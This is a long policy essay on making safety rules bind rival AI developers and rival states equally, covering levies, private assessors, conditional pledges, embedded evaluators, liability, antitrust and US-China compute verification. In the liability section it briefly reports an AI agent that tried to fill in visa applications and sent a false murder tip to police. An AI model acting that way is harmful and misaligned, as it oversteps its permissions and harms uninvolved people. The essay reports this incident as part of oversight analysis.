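The most specific claim came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The wording quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) covers "any" such decision. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a narrower pledge about major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it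 would work.

In November 2024, the White House published President Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a stronger record than a minister's remark in an interview.

Bessent's words also leave open what "involved" means. The Guardian cited media reports that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and ten officers splitting the work would have 36 seconds. Either arrangement would involve a human in every decision, but an officer with 3.6 seconds could do little more than approve it.

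The sentence deleted from the September draft would have required a person to review targets before a strike, which is close to what Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed. The United States could show it meant the pledge by supporting that sentence when the experts meet again in Geneva in March 2027. China could do the same, but it would then have to accept a rule on weapons that can be switched off.

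## Rules that could bind rival companies equally

A law can bind every company that operates in a country, including those that object, while a treaty binds only the countries that agree to it. A common rule for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should therefore be easier to create than one for the United States and China. Legislators can still write a bad rule or none at all, which leaves companies to rely on pledges, outside evaluators and the courts.

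### Neutral thresholds and an independent enforcer

A neutral threshold is based on something that makes a model dangerous and applies to any developer that reaches it. Compute thresholds apply to everyone but track danger poorly, and revenue thresholds don't track it at all. It would work better to require a short screening test from every developer whose research spending exceeds a low threshold, then apply the full duties only to models that show dangerous abilities.

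Suppose the screening costs $100,000 and the full audit costs $5 million. Birch, with $20 million in revenue, would pay 0.5 per cent of its revenue if its model was harmless. If the model was dangerous, the audit would cost Birch a quarter of its revenue, but exempting Birch would leave a dangerous model unaudited. A levy of 0.1 per cent on every developer's revenue would solve this. Alder would pay $10 million and Birch $20,000, which would cover both audits. Alder might resent paying for its rival's audit, but its bill would rise only from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of revenue.

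The enforcer matters as much as the threshold. The American framework for testing models is secret, which makes favouritism hard to detect. An enforcer should publish its tests and its reasons, be funded by the levy rather than by a yearly political bargain, and have to defend its decisions in court. Appointing its head for a fixed term helps only if the president can't dismiss them at will.

Such a law would put the companies it covers under the same rules and remove most of the unequal burden. It would also give companies with a conditional standard what they say they are waiting for. Its main weakness is that, like rules for open-weight models, it would be hard to enforce against foreign developers.

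### Licensed private assessors

Governments also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments license private regulators instead. The government would decide what results companies must achieve. Private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits, would compete to supply the rules and inspections that achieve those results, and every company would have to hire one. Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI when he and Hadfield first published the idea.

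The division of labour is meant to solve two problems, which *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. Legislatures can't turn goals into technical requirements quickly enough, and when industry writes the standards, people whom nobody elected make choices about values. For example, a government might require a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars and let private regulators work out how to achieve it.

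Car accidents happen often enough for a government to compare regulators' results, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. The government would have to use a substitute measure, such as how often hired attackers get past a model's safeguards. Developers could then prepare for that measure, as they do for public benchmarks.

The precedents are mixed. Clark and Hadfield treat the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. Two 737 MAX planes crashed after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification. Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about private certifiers of medical devices and the approved regulators of British lawyers. But one medical device certifier, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

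Private regulators need an incentive to test companies carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this with game theory. In the model, a careful regulator earns 1 unit less than a careless one because good tests cost money, but a careless regulator catches no unsafe companies. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to be safe.

If a government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a careful regulator that deters companies from being unsafe earns no bounty and loses money, while a careless one breaks even. Regulators therefore become careless, and companies stop being safe. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

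Suppose the payment is 2 per company and a careful regulator makes 1. If the government discovers half of all missed violations, a careless regulator also makes 1 on average, so the government has to discover more than half for careful work to be more profitable. Doubling the payment would lower that threshold to a quarter, though Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead to over-regulation when the risks are low. The government needs its own experts either way, which weakens one of the main reasons for using private regulators.

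Regulatory markets can also lead to unequal enforcement. If Alder's assessor is strict and Birch's is lenient, the two companies face different standards under the same law, and Alder has a reason to switch assessors. The government could assign the assessors, as Anthropic proposes, but this would reduce the competition that is supposed to improve them. Or it could let companies choose, have a second assessor repeat a few audits, and suspend the licence of any assessor that repeatedly misses problems the second one finds.

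Enforcers also lack a settled standard to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that the industry will probably need shared, uniformly enforced technical standards on the risk of losing control of AI. But developers' current claims about that risk are too vague to confirm or refute, and no accepted method measures whether a model would try to undermine human control. A law passed now could require developers to test, report and admit inspectors, but a precise limit on loss-of-control risk would be premature.

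### A pledge that takes effect only when all sign

If no legislature acts, developers could each promise to slow down on condition that all the others do too. In a simple example, four equal developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each decide whether to wait. A developer that waits loses 10 points but makes a disaster less likely, which gives each of the four, itself included, 4 points. The table shows what a single developer gets.

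| Number of others waiting | If it waits | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |

A developer that waits loses 10 and gains only 4 from its own waiting, so it is always 6 worse off than if it raced. Without an agreement, all four developers race and get 0, although each would get 4 × 4 − 10 = 6 if they all waited.

Now suppose that the pledge to wait binds no one until all four developers have signed. A developer that signs while another refuses loses nothing, because the pledge never takes effect. If the other three have signed, the last developer gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing. The offer is also a good test of sincerity, because a developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did has no obvious excuse for not signing. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar, but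 it doesn't require rivals to sign anything, and no shared check triggers it.

Under the pledge, a developer that secretly races gets 12 while the three honest ones get 2 each, so they need checks, though not perfect ones. If these figures are monthly and the pledge lasts a year but collapses when someone catches a cheat, each developer gets 72 over the year if all four keep the pledge. A cheat caught after three months gets 36, and one caught after nine months gets 108. A cheat comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than six months. This assumes the others would abandon the pledge after catching a cheat. Since they would still get 2 a month each by keeping it, a cheat might gamble that they will.

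The other weakness is that one refusal blocks everyone. Suppose waiting would cost Dogwood 20 because it is short of money. If all four waited, it would get 16 − 20 = −4, so it refuses, and the other three each miss out on a gain of 6. They could require only three signatures, but then even developers with equal costs would each want to be the fourth, which gets 12 without waiting. Paying Dogwood would work better. If the others each gave it 2, they would each keep 4 and Dogwood would end up with 2.

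Clothing companies have tried something similar. In 2012 a factory safety agreement for Bangladesh was due to take effect once four companies had joined. Only two had joined by April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The condition on numbers had not persuaded enough companies to sign, and it took the disaster to get many of them to sign a successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Clark and Hadfield describe how arbitrators could enforce its members' promises, under a board that included trade unions and had a chair from the UN's labour agency.

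A conditional pledge removes the gap between what a developer asks of everyone and what it does today. A developer like Dogwood still bears an unequal burden unless the others compensate it. The signatories must also decide who counts as "all". Leaving out a fifth developer that is only a few months behind would let it race while they wait, but including it would give it a veto.

### Evaluators inside the companies

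The signatories would probably need someone inside each company to catch cheating within six months. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators partly for this purpose, and Anthropic began to admit them in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has employee-like access, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR staff can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

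Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The more Anthropic removes, the closer this power comes to a veto.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this worked in practice. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the 11-week study, but METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some gaps were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

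The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, the company was less sure than in the public version that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The uncertainty missing from the public version was important because Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2.

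Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too and rival companies can copy each other's safety methods. Anthropic says it redacts to avoid speeding up its rivals. That is reasonable for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. A government body or a second evaluator with access to the unredacted text could check whether each deletion was necessary.

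Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks independence, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor. METR also states that several developers, including Anthropic, give it access and tokens for its research. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the point about revocation still holds because no law requires Anthropic to keep the evaluators.

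Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR's main power is to publish. But working for the government doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will be tough. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released secret recordings that suggested her colleagues were too deferential to Goldman Sachs.

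Equal scrutiny of rival companies requires the same tests and the same kind of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a small pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, run over the same four weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The pilot was voluntary and short, but it shows that four competitors will accept the same examiner.

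The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks for less. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
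2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Anthropic presents its work with METR partly as a way to fulfil this pledge. Another signatory could hire a friendly auditor for a few weeks and make the same claim, because requiring an outside assessment doesn't by itself determine how much the assessor sees or publishes. The Accord formally treats its signatories alike but creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting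 responsibility.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt a common minimum for access, redaction and publication. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment. This proposal easily passes the role-reversal test because Anthropic is already doing what it asks of them. A law would also prevent Anthropic from dismissing the evaluators.

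### Liability whatever a company promised

A developer that breaks an ambitious public safety promise can get into more legal trouble than a rival that promised nothing. Strict liability avoids this by making a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was and whatever it had said. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. Amodei supports a less strict standard, reasonable care, under which a victim has to show that the developer was careless.

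Liability can change a developer's choice without any agreement among developers. In the four-developer example, a developer that races reduces the other three's payoffs by 4 each, or 12 in all. If it had to pay for that harm, its gain of 6 from racing would become a loss of 6, whatever the others did. If it had to pay for only half, it would do equally well by racing or waiting. Liability would therefore deter racing only if courts recovered more than half of the harm.

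The same liability law deters a rich developer far more than a poor one, because a company can pay only what it has. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion in damage, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. Alder can pay the full amount, so the safeguard saves it $10 million on average. If Birch would go bankrupt after paying $50 million, the safeguard saves it only $250,000 on average, so Birch skips it.

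Compulsory insurance would correct this, but it would be expensive. The average damage from Birch's release is $20 million, so an insurer would charge about that much, which is roughly what Birch earns in a year. That burden is unequal, but it reflects the danger of the release. If Birch can't afford the premium even with the safeguard, its revenue depends on exposing other people to losses it couldn't repay.

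American nuclear reactor operators must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers, all of them contribute, up to a limit that Congress set. Each one therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. Frontier developers could share risks similarly, but they would find it harder to let each other inspect their work, because they compete for the same customers and most reactor operators didn't.

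Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. The last effect is plausible because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself. Open-weight developers would face more liability because they can't monitor or recall copies of their models. The added liability is fair when the lack of control caused the harm, but less so when a user heavily modified a model that was safe to publish.

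Victims also need to know whom to sue. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that months earlier one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose all such incidents immediately and help repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to a real mandate. The order also covers Anthropic's rivals. Without such disclosure, liability would fall mostly on the companies that investigate themselves and report what they find.

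The largest gap in liability is a catastrophe so bad that nobody can collect damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. If an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, a court might add $100 million in damages. Courts would find it very hard to estimate such odds, and a developer might have no small accidents before a large one. Liability is therefore a poor replacement for testing before release, though it is a useful addition.

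### Competition law

The pledge carries the greatest legal risk of these mechanisms. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their loss. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

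The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, because companies may lawfully make the same decision independently. Four endorsements within nine hours look coordinated, but rivals often respond quickly to each other's announcements. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Complying with such a law is legally much safer than making a private pledge to do the same thing.

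A good motive would not necessarily make the pledge legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful. Official encouragement may not help either. In 1940 the Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices. The president's signature on the Accord therefore doesn't make every agreement reached at its meetings legal.

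The Associated Press reports that Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both have a point. OpenAI can improve its monitoring, admit evaluators or publish its methods without permission, and rivals can usually share safety research. But a joint limit on how fast companies release better models restricts what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

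In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which exchanges of safety information are acceptable, without giving a few large developers the permission to coordinate that Cohere fears. But guidance only describes what regulators intend to do, so it can't stop private customers from suing, as they did in the September case.

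Congress took a middle course for joint research ventures in 1984. Companies that notify the government of a venture face only actual damages in an antitrust suit, instead of triple damages, and courts must weigh the venture's benefits against its harm to competition. A similar law for AI safety agreements would still let customers sue over a real cartel, but companies that made an honest mistake would owe less.

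Even then, the law would have to protect companies that are not part of the agreement. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld a plastic conduit manufacturer's right to damages in 1988. Frontier developers could similarly exclude open-weight models by writing a standard that only closed models can meet. Congress could protect only agreements that are public, expire after a year or two, do not cover prices, and are open to any developer on the same terms.

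## Agreements that could bind rival states equally

A court can punish a company that breaks a safety law, but no court could make the United States or China switch off a data centre. An agreement between them would last only while each could see that the other was keeping it. Even a government that wanted both sides to slow down would have reason to race if it thought the other could cheat in secret. Researchers have therefore worked mostly on ways to check compliance, and two detailed draft agreements build on that work. Both drafts give the two countries almost the same duties, though these would burden one country more than the other.

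### What the two countries would have to check

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing power is one of the most promising targets for monitoring, because frontier AI can't do without it. Advanced chips are also physical objects that only a few companies make, whereas anyone can secretly copy a trained model. The US and China would need to know where the chips are, what the large data centres are doing with them, and whether the other side has a secret site. These checks depend on one another, because a complete list of chips doesn't show what they are being used to train, and even perfect monitoring of declared data centres gives little assurance if a tenth of the chips are somewhere else.

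The checks also have to be fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By its figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take two years to reach that limit, a cluster of 10,000 would take just over a day, and 100,000 would take less than three hours. Inspectors could visit the smallest cluster once a month but would have to watch the larger ones continuously.

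### How the checks would work

Each country would start by giving the other a register of its large chip clusters, with locations, types and serial numbers. Each would then check the other's register against the sales records of Nvidia, Huawei and other suppliers to find chips that had been sold but not declared. Governments could begin this almost immediately. But the records miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to a million H100s have probably reached China that way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the world had 20 million, the untraced chips would number 300,000, more than enough for a banned training run if somebody could bring them together unnoticed.

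Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could move them unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could start physical inspections at once, whereas most other methods need years of development. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are there, but a chip running an existing model for customers looks the same as one training a new model. They also can't visit an undeclared site that nobody suspects.

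Devices in a data centre could limit what its chips are used for. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The operator could still run models for customers but would struggle to train a large one. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, but it would fail if researchers learned to train efficiently over slow connections.

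Other devices would record what the chips do. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a four-step method.

1. A tap on the network cables copies the data that passes between chips.
2. The operator stores the copy and gives the inspector only a signed hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the data.
3. The inspector later picks some records at random, and the operator has to produce the originals.
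4. A secure computer reruns that work and reports only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the work matched the operator's declaration.

The inspector needs to check only a small sample of the records. If 2 per cent of them conceal banned work, a random sample of 200 has a less than 2 per cent chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of missing all of it. The taps can't detect anything on chips they aren't connected to.

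Chips could also have built-in mechanisms that report their location or stop them from working without permission. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Research cited by Scher and colleagues estimated that good versions of these mechanisms were two to five years away.

Estimates for the whole system vary. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks countries could check data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but expects severe political obstacles to checking AI inside weapons. The AI Futures Project expects the main devices to take one to two years. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new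 data centre. But Amodo, a company that builds such tools, still asks governments and developers in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* which claims they most need to check. Governments could therefore count chips well before they could verify what the chips were doing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

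Each country would rely mainly on its own intelligence services to find secret sites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can spot the power lines and the waste heat. A cheat might hide the chips in an aluminium smelter, which uses that much power anyway, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too.

Interviews can reveal smaller projects, including banned research that needs hardly any chips. Inspectors could question AI researchers, chip sellers and electricians. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a rival to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Interviews need no new technology, but they depend on witnesses willing to talk.

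The table shows how useful Scher and colleagues think each method would be to one country checking another.

| Method | Cluster of 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | High | High | High | High |
| Sales records | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Satellite images | High | Some | Little | Little |
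| Power use | High | Little | Little | Little |
| Interviews and informants | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High |

Some of these ratings seem too high. A cheating government can file a false report, so reporting is useful mainly alongside sales records. Whistleblowers may also be rare in a secret military project, particularly in China.

### Two draft agreements

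Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt AI progress, perhaps for decades. Plan A would let progress continue at a pace shared by the US and China. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

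| | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed up to a shared ceiling on capability, which rises over time |
| **Inspection** | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, and up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year | Each country audits the other's declared data centres |
| **Disputes** | The US and China must agree | The governments bargain case by case |
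| **Last resort** | Sabotage, seizure or military attack | Destruction of both countries' new data centres |

Alder's model from the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ by a factor of 120. Companies could keep using models they already had, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Any new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so each country's inspectors could stop training runs in the other country.

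Countries would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared site. They would have 120 days to register these clusters, although the paper's timetable allows two years to find the smallest. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The inspection clause has a serious flaw. An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, must agree unanimously before anyone inspects a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A council of two could instead let each member order a fixed number of inspections that the other can't block.

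The same veto protects both countries from formal penalties. The council can demand extra monitoring, confiscate chips or call for sanctions, but only if both members agree that somebody broke the rules. If the US caught China cheating, it could only impose its own sanctions, leave the treaty, or take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the actions are measured. A country that leaves has to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. That requirement might work against a small state, but it is hard to imagine either great power complying.

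Plan A relies on a different threat. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on reserves of chips. This would remove much of the advantage of breaking the deal to race, and might avoid a war over the data centres.

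But Plan A has no rule for settling ordinary disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI might keep learning on the job, and American regulators want the method banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to the ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that neither government would put its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this arrangement would be better than the present one, and that the project would welcome a better procedure.

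The critic is right that the gap is large, but a default rule would fill part of it. The ceiling could stay where it was until both governments agreed to raise it. This would favour the more cautious government, and the impatient one might leave the agreement, but both would know in advance what would happen if they disagreed.

### Who moves first

The Baruch Plan failed partly because each side wanted the other to give something up first. Step-by-step exchange divides concessions into small pieces, and neither side starts a new step until it has checked that the other completed the last one.

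Suppose each country loses 10 points by complying with an agreement and gains 16 when the other complies. A country that did everything first could lose 10 points and get nothing. If they divide the agreement into ten equal steps, each country loses 1 point and gains 1.6 at each step, so a country can lose at most 1 point at any step if the other cheats. A country that cheats at the third step saves 1 point but gives up a net gain of 0.6 at each of the seven remaining steps, or 4.2 in total.

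A country still gains by cheating at the ninth step, when it saves 1 and gives up only 0.6. If both countries expect that, they have less reason to trust each other at the eighth, and cooperation can then fail at each earlier step in turn. The agreement should therefore have no final step. It could instead provide a continuing benefit, such as access to chips, that would stop as soon as either side cheated.

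Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty. The two countries would first make a joint declaration, promise not to start AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and disclose limited information about their chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, describe their most important AI systems to each other once a year, and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test the checks. The treaty would begin only after that, and nearly all of its burdens would take effect at once. A better plan would phase in this last stage too, for example by putting one data centre in each country under full monitoring, then five, then all of them.

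Scher and colleagues concede that gradual steps give a cheating state more time to hide chips. Both governments can reduce that risk without an agreement by collecting sales records and satellite images now. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

The pause in AI research that Lifland favours would be a much larger first step, meant partly to show China that the US was serious. If the talks failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, but it might already have used up much of its short lead. A 60-day pause, extended only if China admitted inspectors to one large site, would risk much less of that lead. President Kennedy set a good precedent in 1963 when he stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere for as long as others did the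 same, and a treaty followed within two months.

The two governments have done little of this so far. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of their first official AI talks modest. The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles an early step in the plan by Scher and colleagues. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures, which would be valuable even if neither government wanted a treaty yet.

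No sequence of steps guarantees that an agreement will last. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can detect a violation but can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. One of Plan A's authors estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that a slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of nearly 7 per cent a year.

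### Secrets, software and other countries

Governments and companies fear that inspectors would steal their secrets. The hashes and the secure computer address much of this concern, because the inspector never sees the original data. The taps themselves might leak, so in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests that the operator use its own taps to monitor everything the inspector's taps send out. But a register of data centres is also a list of targets, and no device can change that. The draft treaty allows lighter checks at military sites, which protects secrets but creates an obvious place to cheat.

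Plan A would instead make many secrets public, including the code that companies use to train their models. Its co-author estimates that this would let secret projects use 38 per cent of the progress in capabilities, compared with 7 per cent under strict secrecy. In return, the outside world would get 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety decisions, instead of none.

The critique of Plan A warns that its monitoring would let governments read nearly everything ordinary users did with AI. The plan reserves computing power equal to only 100,000 H100s for fully private use. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share. But each country would be checking whether the other was racing, and would have little reason to object if the other government spied on its own citizens.

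Better software has historically cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the reduction over five years would be a factor of 243, so a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, twice as much as Alder's. The treaty would therefore ban research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, which makes this ban the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

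Plan A would slow software progress and add chips instead, because chips are easier to guard than ideas. In the online discussion of the plan, a critic wanted penalties for sharing new methods. An author replied that penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments ever had the will. A contributor to the project suggested instead letting software improve and severely limiting the supply of chips, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

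The treaty also assumes that inspectors can concentrate on training, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research. That assumption has become less plausible. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for automated research, so an agreement would also have to control what finished models do. The network-tap design could help, because it can record which model ran on which chip and when, but inspectors would have to examine far more computing work.

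Countries outside an agreement could also take the lead. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the US and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They propose refusing chips to countries that don't join, while letting them rent chips under supervision. This gives a lot of influence to places such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the machines needed to produce them. Neither draft gives these places an equal say. The treaty lets the US and China decide who joins their council, and Plan A treats other countries as observers with little or no vote, though they would share in the benefits.

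A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the opposite worry, that China would gain from slowing America even if its own secret project failed. The AI Futures Project gives such a secret effort less than a 10 per cent chance of winning in its scenario, although the co-author quoted above puts the risk that one would overtake the deal, or nearly overtake it, at around 20 per cent. But Chinese companies would have to slow down as well as American ones, so China would gain only if it valued a slower America more than its own lost progress.

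### The same duties at different cost

The treaty would set the same training limit for the US and China but would mostly freeze the American lead, since Chinese companies could no longer train models to match the ones American companies kept running. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a cost of their plan, but the US would mainly lose the chance to extend it. Plan A's shared ceiling, by contrast, would let China catch up, and Astral Codex Ten argues that China would agree for that reason, since it was losing the race and would now tie.

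Plan A treats the two countries less equally if the deal fails. Each country's reserve of chips would reflect the balance of power before the deal. If the US had 30 units of computing power and China had 6, and each put a third in reserve, the US would return to the race with 10 units and China with 2. American negotiators would probably object to that rule if the numbers were reversed. But they could argue that equal reserves would reward China for breaking the deal, so the US may agree only if the reserves are unequal.

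Destroying the data centres could also hurt one country more than the other. Suppose they supported 10 per cent of the American economy and 4 per cent of the Chinese one. China could then threaten to end the deal over an unrelated dispute, such as tariffs, knowing that the US would suffer more. According to the critique of Plan A, American officials would see this danger and refuse the deal. The two countries could reduce the danger by limiting how much of their economies depended on data centres that either could force the other to destroy.

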